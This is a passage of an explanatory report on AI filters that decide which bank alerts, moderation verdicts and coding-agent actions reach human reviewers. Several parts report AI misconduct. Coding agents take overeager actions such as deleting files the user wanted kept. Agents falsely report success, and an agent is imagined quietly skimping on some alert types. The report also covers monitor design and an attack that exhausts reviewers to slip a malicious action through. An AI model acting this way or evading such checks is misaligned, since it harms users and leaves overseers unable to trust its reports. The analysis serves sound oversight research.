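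This result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt supplied the accuracy, which is the hard part to know. A spreadsheet could do the remaining calculation. When the prompt omitted the accuracy, the score fell to about 84 percent. The model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

Even the 84 percent figure overstates how well the model judges what to escalate. When a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98 percent, so any invented figure below that leads the model to escalate, which is usually right. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 75 percent, so the exact figure is more likely to change the decision, and the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. Bank alerts don't come with a hint, so a bank needs another way to find out how far it can trust each verdict.

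### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) developed a content moderation method in which a second, much simpler statistical model predicts whether the language model's verdict is right. The language model itself doesn't decide whether to escalate.

The language model has to answer with a single digit that stands for one of four answers: the post breaks the rule, the post doesn't break it, the evidence is inconclusive, or the rule is unclear. The predictor uses the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible digits, the confidence it reported, and whether it chose one of the last two answers. Those two also help with routing, since a video with a missing transcript can go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear rule goes back to the people who write the policy.

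The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64 percent of the cost of a mistake, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when errors drive customers away. Under the cost rule, a verdict is worth reviewing only if its chance of being right is below 36 percent. But the cheapest cut-off on the predictor's score was close to 50 percent, so the score is apparently not an exact probability.

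In one test, GPT-4o-mini gave about 900 verdicts on text, and 150 were wrong. The table compares the predictor with a common simple method, which escalates a verdict when the top answer is only slightly more likely than the second. The numbers of mistakes caught follow from the accuracy scores that Bachar and colleagues report. The last column counts each uncaught mistake as 1 and each review as 0.64.

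| | Verdicts reviewed | Wrong verdicts caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Simple method | 331 | 117 | 245 |
| Predictor | 148 | 105 | 140 |

The predictor caught almost as many mistakes as the simple method with fewer than half the reviews. But it cost only slightly less than having no reviewers at all, while the simple method cost much more than having none. The researchers report a larger saving, 71 percent compared with the simple method, because their formula counts each caught mistake twice, as a gain and as a reduction in losses.

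The ranking changes with a bank's costs. If a mistake costs as much as 40 reviews, the simple method costs about 41 and the predictor about 49, because the predictor missed twelve more mistakes, and these cost more than the reviews it saved. The bank would have to retune the predictor to escalate more.

The predictor lowered costs for all seven models tested on text, but on 1,500 short videos in twelve languages, some models' costs were no lower than with the simple method. The predictor also has to learn from verdicts that somebody has already marked right or wrong. The text test used about 3,500 of these, and a bank has few of them for alerts that its filter closed.

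Bachar and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step made it more confident and its confidence less accurate. Reasoning helped in the previous experiment, but there the models already had an accuracy figure and were reasoning about what to do with it. Reasoning may well help a model apply a threshold without helping it estimate how often it is right.

### A filter for an agent's own actions

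Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a filter of this kind in everyday use. In its "auto mode", a separate language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic explains how this works in a March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Some routine actions go ahead without a check. For all others, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool output because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it was given both. A version given only the actions let the fewest dangerous ones through, but it also blocked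 actions the user had plainly asked for.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Actions it flags go to the second stage, which reads the same material and reasons before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second comes from 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting something it thought was in the way. The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it more than doubled the number of overeager actions that got through.

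The 17 percent represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. The user hears about it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps interruptions rare, and a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

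### Why an independent test found 81 percent

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system on 128 tasks and found that it missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. They say this result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figure.

The tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which objects the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The classifier did not check 37 percent of the actions that changed something, because it doesn't cover actions of that kind. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3 percent of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9 percent of those it should have allowed.

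The best explanation of the remaining gap comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same tasks. The researchers ran newer versions of Claude Code and two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 54 percent of the forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93 percent and Qwen Code's missed 80 percent. Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

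Yang and colleagues then looked at what the checkers could have known. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this.

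When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers made far fewer errors of both kinds on the same actions.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

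(The first column differs from the rates above because the checkers judged the actions again. On three occasions Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, so a single run says little about a small sample.)

The agents improved too. When they repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none of them attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't have the same effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code blocked 134 with the stronger model, up from 23.

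So most of the 81 percent reflects rules that nobody had written down. This doesn't fully excuse the checkers, because a careful assistant that doesn't know whose files it may delete would ask. But it suggests that an organisation will often gain more from writing its policy in full than from buying a better model. The researchers' rules were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and a real compliance department can't expect to match that.

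The study also shows a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool output. When a range of models were told the rules, showing them the output cut their misses from 9 to 2 percent, because a checker sometimes needs it to see whose job or file a command affects. Showing the output didn't help when the models weren't told the rules.

Anthropic has since reported better results on clearer cases. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89 percent of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. This result is weak evidence of how well it would handle ambiguous requests like those in the other two studies.

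### Tests on bank alerts

There is very little published evidence for bank alerts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, or what a decision cost in dollars. Without those two figures, nobody can use the cost rule to set a threshold.

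*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) is the closest published test of the decision about what to escalate. It uses mainly synthetic alerts that imitate confidential data from the bank Spar Nord, and it doesn't name the language models tested. The last column applies the earlier costs of $50 per review and $2,000 per miss to the paper's results.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Cost per 100 suspicious alerts |
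|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | $66,000 |
| Ordinary machine learning | 42% | 66% | $76,000 |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 46% | 71% | $66,000 |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | $90,000 |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 53% | 75% | $57,000 |

The language model alone did worst on cost, and 38 percent of its citations were to documents it hadn't received. It did much better when the system retrieved the bank's policies, customer records and similar past alerts, rejected invented citations, and tested whether the recommendation changed without a key piece of evidence.

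Torres and colleagues rank the methods by a score that gives precision and recall equal weight, which puts fixed rules last. At these costs, however, fixed rules beat ordinary machine learning because a miss costs so much more than a review. No method found more of the suspicious alerts than fixed rules, and the best language-model system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts.

Having an agent investigate cases can make decisions worse. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an agent the doubtful cases from a conventional fraud classifier run on synthetic mobile payments. The classifier alone was right in 71.7 percent of the sample and the agent in 65.0 percent. When the two disagreed, the classifier was usually right, and the agent gave a coherent explanation for each of its own errors.

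Other tests leave out the difficulty of finding rare cases. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,000 synthetic transactions, half of them laundering. In a set like that, an agent that catches 90 percent of suspicious cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others has a precision of 90 percent, meaning that 90 percent of the cases it flags are suspicious. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 50 that deserve attention, the same agent would escalate 45 of those and 95 others, and its precision would be 32 percent.

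*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent using a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on tracing stolen cryptocurrency in 24 real incidents. On average, about 81 percent of the transfers the agent reported belonged to the case. But each task began with known transfers from a known incident, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to investigate.

One system has run on live alerts in a financial institution. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that over one month with three analysts, the system's yield (presumably the share of alerts worth pursuing) was 89 percent, compared with 61 percent for the old rules. The number of alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so the system found roughly twice as many useful ones. However, the language model wrote explanations for the analysts and did not close any alerts.

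Vendors publish more impressive figures. Hawk says that its agent, tested on three months of alerts at its customer Alviere, escalated every confirmed case and recommended closing 98 percent of the alerts that analysts had considered false positives. These figures measure agreement with the analysts, so if the analysts had wrongly closed an alert about a money launderer, the agent's recommendation to close it would have counted as a success. However, Hawk says the agent also flagged some suspicious activity on its own.

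### Can an agent judge its own work?

An agent that closes an alert also judges whether its investigation was good enough. If it searches for news about a customer and finds nothing, the customer may be innocent or the search may have failed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for computer-security alerts that records these two possibilities separately, so that an empty search doesn't count as evidence of innocence.

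Agents also report success when they have failed, and other language models are poor at detecting this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared detection methods by letting each flag 10 percent of an agent's runs for human review. Random selection would find about 10 percent of the false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13 percent and a small statistical model found 72 percent. The statistical model took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. Half of the statistical model's flags were false alarms, which is a good rate for a filter that sends cases to a person but too poor for one that acts without human review.

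An agent's explanation may also sway a judge that reads it. The agent in Sharma's test explained its errors coherently, and Anthropic's classifier did worse when it was given the coding agent's explanations and tool output as well as its actions.

An agent could also put less effort into some kinds of alert without telling anyone. Suppose a bank's agent investigates alerts about card payments thoroughly but does much less work on alerts about customers' transfers to relatives in poor countries. The bank couldn't assume that the agent's miss rate on card payments also applied to those transfers. It would have to test each type of alert separately, using test cases that the agent can't tell apart from its ordinary work.

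## How does filtering change what human reviewers do?

The cost rule assumes that a review has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of finding the truth. In practice, how well people review depends on how many cases they get and how many of those turn out to matter. A filter changes both. The agent that filters usually also writes the notes that reviewers read.

### Approval fatigue

The coding agent Claude Code originally passed almost everything on to its user, asking before it ran most commands or changed files. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

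Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but users are clearly willing to reject some requests.

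To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave its classifier the same commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
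|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. A tester who checked only what the classifier let through would have added very little, since testers blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed (5 percent), compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed presumably looked harmless to people too.

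Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not be the cause of this drop, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since even testers early in a session missed about five out of six.

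The testers had nothing at risk, and a developer working on a live database would probably read more carefully. They also had a coding task to do, while the classifier's only job was to look for dangerous actions. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a tester who refused every command would have had a perfect score. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and it advertises that business customers who use it ship about 25 percent more code changes. Still, the gap is so large that the classifier would probably do better than human reviewers on obviously dangerous commands even after accounting for these objections.

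The company's data from real use are weaker evidence, because users choose between manual approval and the classifier, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, as did 2.4 percent of those with the classifier.

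According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script. A filter that sends fewer prompts helps with the problem of users letting agents approve their own actions, but it doesn't make unclear prompts clearer.

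Reviewers' fatigue can also affect the filter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than a wish to let the system decide alone next time. An agent that learned its escalation policy from past approvals would stop asking about whatever tired people had approved without careful review.

### When more escalation lets more through

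Escalating more actions to human reviewers may catch fewer problems if the reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions a coding agent might take, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked.

A language model then labelled the same actions three times, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

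κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. If reviewers would agree on half of all cases by luck and actually agree on 76 percent, kappa is 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. These reviewers were not people, so the figure is a poor guide to how often human reviewers would disagree. It does show how much the "right" escalations depend on the reviewer's tolerance for risk.

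The simulation uses a separate, imaginary human whose chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th on. Turan varied how much the filter escalated and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the filter or the reviewer missed them.

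| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything is worse than leaving some actions to a rather weak filter. But as Turan says, this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each case. Nobody fitted the formula to real people, and it doesn't account for reviewers recovering after a break. The best shares of actions to escalate also don't transfer to a bank, because about two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous.

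An attacker can exploit the same formula. Suppose the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the filter escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to get the malicious action approved 40 percent of the time. If the filter escalates 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the attack ever succeeds. A launderer with enough accounts could try something similar by setting off many alerts that have innocent explanations.

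Turan's reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. The number of reviews therefore can't be the only factor. Another is probably how rarely reviewers find a problem.

### Looking for something rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from about 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

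Searchers can miss more targets because targets and harmless items have become harder to tell apart, which psychologists call lower sensitivity, or because they demand more evidence before calling something a target, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

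A reviewer who adopts a stricter criterion is in effect running a second filter with a threshold that nobody chose. Being stricter is partly sensible, because a doubtful case is more likely to be innocent when only 1 percent of cases are real than when half are. But the right criterion also depends on what a miss costs, and there is no reason to expect a reviewer's instinct to match the bank's figures of $50 and $2,000.

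In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed most misses to inattention. This may be compatible with the stricter criterion, because someone whose mind is wandering and who keeps answering "nothing here" misses targets but also raises fewer false alarms, which can look like caution about reporting targets in the data. The explanation matters because breaks and more varied work might help a bored reviewer but not one who has learned to expect nothing.

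Attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms.

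Searchers usually look at these images for seconds, while a bank investigator may read the records behind an alert for hours. The effect is also stronger when people learn after each answer whether they were right, and bank reviewers rarely find out. But large banks file roughly one SAR for every 25 alerts, or 4 percent, which is similar to the 2 to 5 percent rates used in most of the experiments on rare targets.

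A filter can make suspicious cases more common in the queue, but some types will still be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports how well players found 78 kinds of illegal item in a search game. They spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If an agent sends a team 39 structuring cases and one case of a new kind of fraud, the team may get very good at spotting structuring and still miss the fraud.

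### A richer queue in breast screening

More than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on healthy women. If software filtered out the images least likely to show cancer, cancer would be more common in the images radiologists still reviewed.

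*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old mammograms, half from women later diagnosed with cancer. Three radiologists read them without knowing that proportion, first on their own and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI system's score and markings. The researchers compared both rounds with the decisions other radiologists had originally made during ordinary screening.

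| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women wrongly recalled (of 379) | Correct decisions (of 758) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 605 |
| Richer list, no AI | 307 | 124 | 562 |
| Richer list, with AI | 284 | 53 | 610 |

On the richer list, the radiologists found 75 more cancers but recalled 118 more healthy women. They had apparently relaxed their criterion, as the search experiments would predict, without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Other differences may have contributed, since the original radiologists could see the women's symptoms and biopsy history and knew that a recall would affect a real patient.

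A relaxed criterion may be right for a filter. If a miss is 40 times as bad as an extra review, a third more catches can justify more false alarms. The manager should still know that the extra catches came from relaxing the criterion, because the next stage has to deal with the false alarms.

### Following the machine's suggestion

With the AI's help, the same radiologists took an average of 13 seconds instead of 21 to double-read each woman's set of four images, and they wrongly called back far fewer women. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept an automated suggestion even though their own evidence points the other way.

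The AI mostly led the radiologists to change their readings to "healthy". In their individual readings, they changed from suspicious to healthy 168 times and from healthy to suspicious only six times. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 were wrong. A reviewer who ignored the AI would therefore usually do worse, which is why automation bias is hard to train away.

The direction of the bias probably came from the AI's threshold. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set it to match radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and then used it on a list where half the women had cancer. A bank could easily make the same mistake by calibrating an agent's "probably innocent" label on all alerts and then showing it next to the escalated ones, where it will be too reassuring.

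### The agent also writes the summary

An agent that escalates an alert usually sends a draft narrative with it, so it chooses which evidence the reviewer sees as well as which cases. If the narrative says that the customer runs a market stall, the reviewer can check whether the deposits fit a stall's income. But if the agent looked up a different person with the same name, the narrative won't show the mistake, because the agent didn't detect it.

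Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. That is about 60 of the 95 runs in which a person reading the full record could have found a warning that the agents had passed over. An agent that ignores such evidence while it works is unlikely to feature it in a summary. (A language model analysed the records, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents go wrong.)

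Reading the full record isn't easy, however. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants had the agent compare the price of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed. Participants also complained that the record of the agent's steps was long and repetitive.

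The researchers then tried shorter presentations. When the answer was wrong, participants noticed 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between designs. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable, and this is a particular danger with a flowchart.

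In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a full interface that linked each item to the agent's record. They compared it with the ordinary display:

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

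Accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer, though that increase is also uncertain because there were so few participants. One likely cause is that the checklist followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green check mark even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. The researchers also made the annotations by hand, so an agent that wrote its own might do worse.

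People take similar shortcuts at work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A bank reviewer who sees "no adverse news found" may treat it the same way.

### Losing sight of ordinary cases

A reviewer who sees only escalated cases has nothing to compare them with. Suppose 60 percent of escalated customers run cash businesses. Reviewers may come to regard a cash business as a warning sign. If 60 percent of the customers whose alerts the agent closed also run one, it doesn't distinguish the two groups, but the reviewers never see those files. New staff are especially prone to this mistake because they have never worked through an unfiltered queue.

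It is hard to predict which way such reviewers will drift. The radiologists became quicker to suspect cancer when it was common. But Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting experiments with the opposite pattern, in which people who got no feedback on their answers widened a category when it became rare. This is called prevalence-induced concept change. In a well-filtered queue, ordinary customers are the rare category, so reviewers might start to accept mildly suspicious customers as ordinary, especially since they get little feedback.

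### Does a shorter queue catch more?

The best argument for filtering is that reviewers can give each case more attention when the queue is short. A team with 100 hours can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 alerts or half an hour on each of 200. If the extra time and the higher share of real cases improve the team's judgement enough, it will find more laundering than it would without filtering, even though the agent has closed some real cases.

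Let R be the filter's recall, d₁ the share of deserving cases that reviewers recognise in the filtered queue, and d₀ the share they would recognise if they saw everything. Filtering finds more when

R × d₁ > d₀.

In the running example, 50 of 1,000 alerts deserve attention and the agent's 200 escalations include 40 of them, so R is 80 percent. Suppose reviewers recognise 70 percent of the deserving cases in the full queue, which means they find 35. If the shorter queue raises their rate to 90 percent, they find 36, one more than without the filter, even though the agent missed ten. If it raises their rate only to 80 percent, they find 32, so the filter has made detection worse, though it still saves 800 reviews.

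The radiologists' detection rate on mammograms rose from 61 to 81 percent when the list contained a higher proportion of cancers. If the higher proportion alone caused the rise, a filter with a recall above about 76 percent would increase the total number of cancers found, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

In one experiment with AI agents, filtering did not help reviewers block more overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. Another saw only the ten that a model had escalated, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9 percent.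 Overreach made up 70 percent of the actions the second group saw, compared with 39 percent for the first, but the second group was apparently no more suspicious.

With 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call. Yan also had a third group write its own rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Participants in all three groups felt in control, so surveying how reviewers feel can't replace measuring what they catch.

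It is sometimes better to let the filter decide alone. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so sending every command to the testers would have made the system less safe. But the test used obvious dangers, and people are more likely to outperform the classifier when the answer depends on information it doesn't have.

An organisation can test which effect is larger by planting cases with known answers among its real ones. It would randomly assign reviewers to a full or a filtered queue and compare their catches and false alarms, since people can catch more simply by flagging more. It should also randomise when in the shift a planted case appears, to avoid the problem in Anthropic's fatigue figures, where the people who reached the later prompts may have differed from the others from the start. To measure the effect of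 the summaries, some reviewers should get a planted case with the agent's summary and others only the records, and some of those summaries should be wrong. Measuring the filter's recall requires a separate check of closed cases.

If reviewers recognise 70 percent of the planted cases in one queue and 90 percent in the other, about 60 planted cases per queue are usually enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 85 and 90 percent takes nearly 700 per queue. The organisation would have to spread these over months, because planting too many at once would raise the proportion of problem cases in the queue and change the reviewer behaviour being measured.

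## Why does a filter's own record not show what it missed?

An organisation can calculate a filter's precision from its reviewers' verdicts, but not its recall, because nobody has reviewed the cases the filter closed.

Suppose a filter handles 10,000 cases and escalates 1,000, and reviewers find that 100 of these deserved it. This could have happened in either of two worlds:

| | First world | Second world |
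|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserving cases found | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |
| Closed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Misses among the closed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Recall | 50% | 91% |

The organisation's files contain only the first four rows, which are the same in both worlds. If each miss costs $2,000, the total cost of misses is $200,000 in the first world and $20,000 in the second.

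A longer record wouldn't show what the filter missed. With ten times as many cases, the organisation would know the filter's precision more exactly but would still have no verdicts on the 90,000 closed cases. The filter's scores help only with cases near the threshold, and a kind of laundering the filter doesn't recognise gets a score far below it.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have the same problem with medical tests. A biopsy is the standard way to find out whether a man has prostate cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* explains that doctors therefore know little about cancer in men below the threshold. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias.

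Some patients with a negative result do get checked, but recall calculated from the checked patients alone can be too high. Suppose that in the first world staff also reviewed 900 of the 9,000 closed cases and found 10 misses. Among the cases with a verdict, 110 deserved escalation and the filter escalated 100 of them, so its recall appears to be 91 percent. That figure is correct for the second world, but recall in the first world is 50 percent because another 90 misses are among the closed cases nobody reviewed.

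In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that applies the rate of misses found among the checked negatives to the unchecked ones. Here the rate is 10 in 900, which implies 100 misses among the 9,000 closed cases and gives the correct recall of 50 percent. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several tests at once.

The correction works only if the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. If staff reviewed those 900 because the police had asked about the customers, the cases would probably include more laundering than usual, and the correction would overestimate the number of misses. It is also unreliable when misses are rare. In the second world, a random check of 900 closed cases has a 35 percent chance of finding no misses, which would give an estimated recall of 100 percent. It has a 7 percent chance of finding three or more,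 which would give an estimate of 77 percent or less.

Even precision can be wrong if reviewers check only some of the escalated cases. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision stays unbiased if only the test result decides who gets checked, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient. For example, a team might have time for only 500 of 1,000 escalated cases and choose those that look worst. If 100 of the 1,000 deserved attention and the team finds 80 of them, precision appears to be 16 percent instead of 10.

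Trained researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies how a program can learn over time from one-sided feedback. The program accepts or rejects one item after another and finds out whether it was right only about the items it accepts, just as someone has to bite into an apple to know whether it is good. This adds a second reason to escalate, because a $50 review also produces a verdict that may improve later decisions.

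A filter that ignores this can go permanently wrong through bad luck. Suppose 4 percent of alerts about a new payment app deserve attention, which is above the 2.5 percent break-even rate. The filter escalates the first 50 to estimate that rate. There is a 40 percent chance that at most one of them deserves attention. The filter then estimates the rate at 2 percent or less and closes all such alerts from then on, so it never gets the verdicts that would correct the estimate.

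The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the filter overestimates the danger of a harmless type of alert, it escalates more alerts of that type, and the verdicts soon bring the estimate down. One-sided feedback therefore pushes a filter towards escalating too little.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that a common kind of statistical model can get stuck in this way when a type of case has nothing in common with the others. If the new alerts resemble older ones, the filter can also learn something about them from the older ones. Their remedy is to keep accepting a type of case while its true rate could plausibly be above the threshold. If one alert in 50 was real, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 percent, so the filter would keep escalating.

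*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* derives a similar rule for a simpler problem, in which the best policy accepts items leniently at first and becomes stricter as verdicts accumulate. The danger varies by setting, though. Helmbold and colleagues proposed accepting some rejected items at random, but according to Jiang and colleagues, a study of spam filters found that this worked less well than following the current best estimate.

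### Lenient and strict judges

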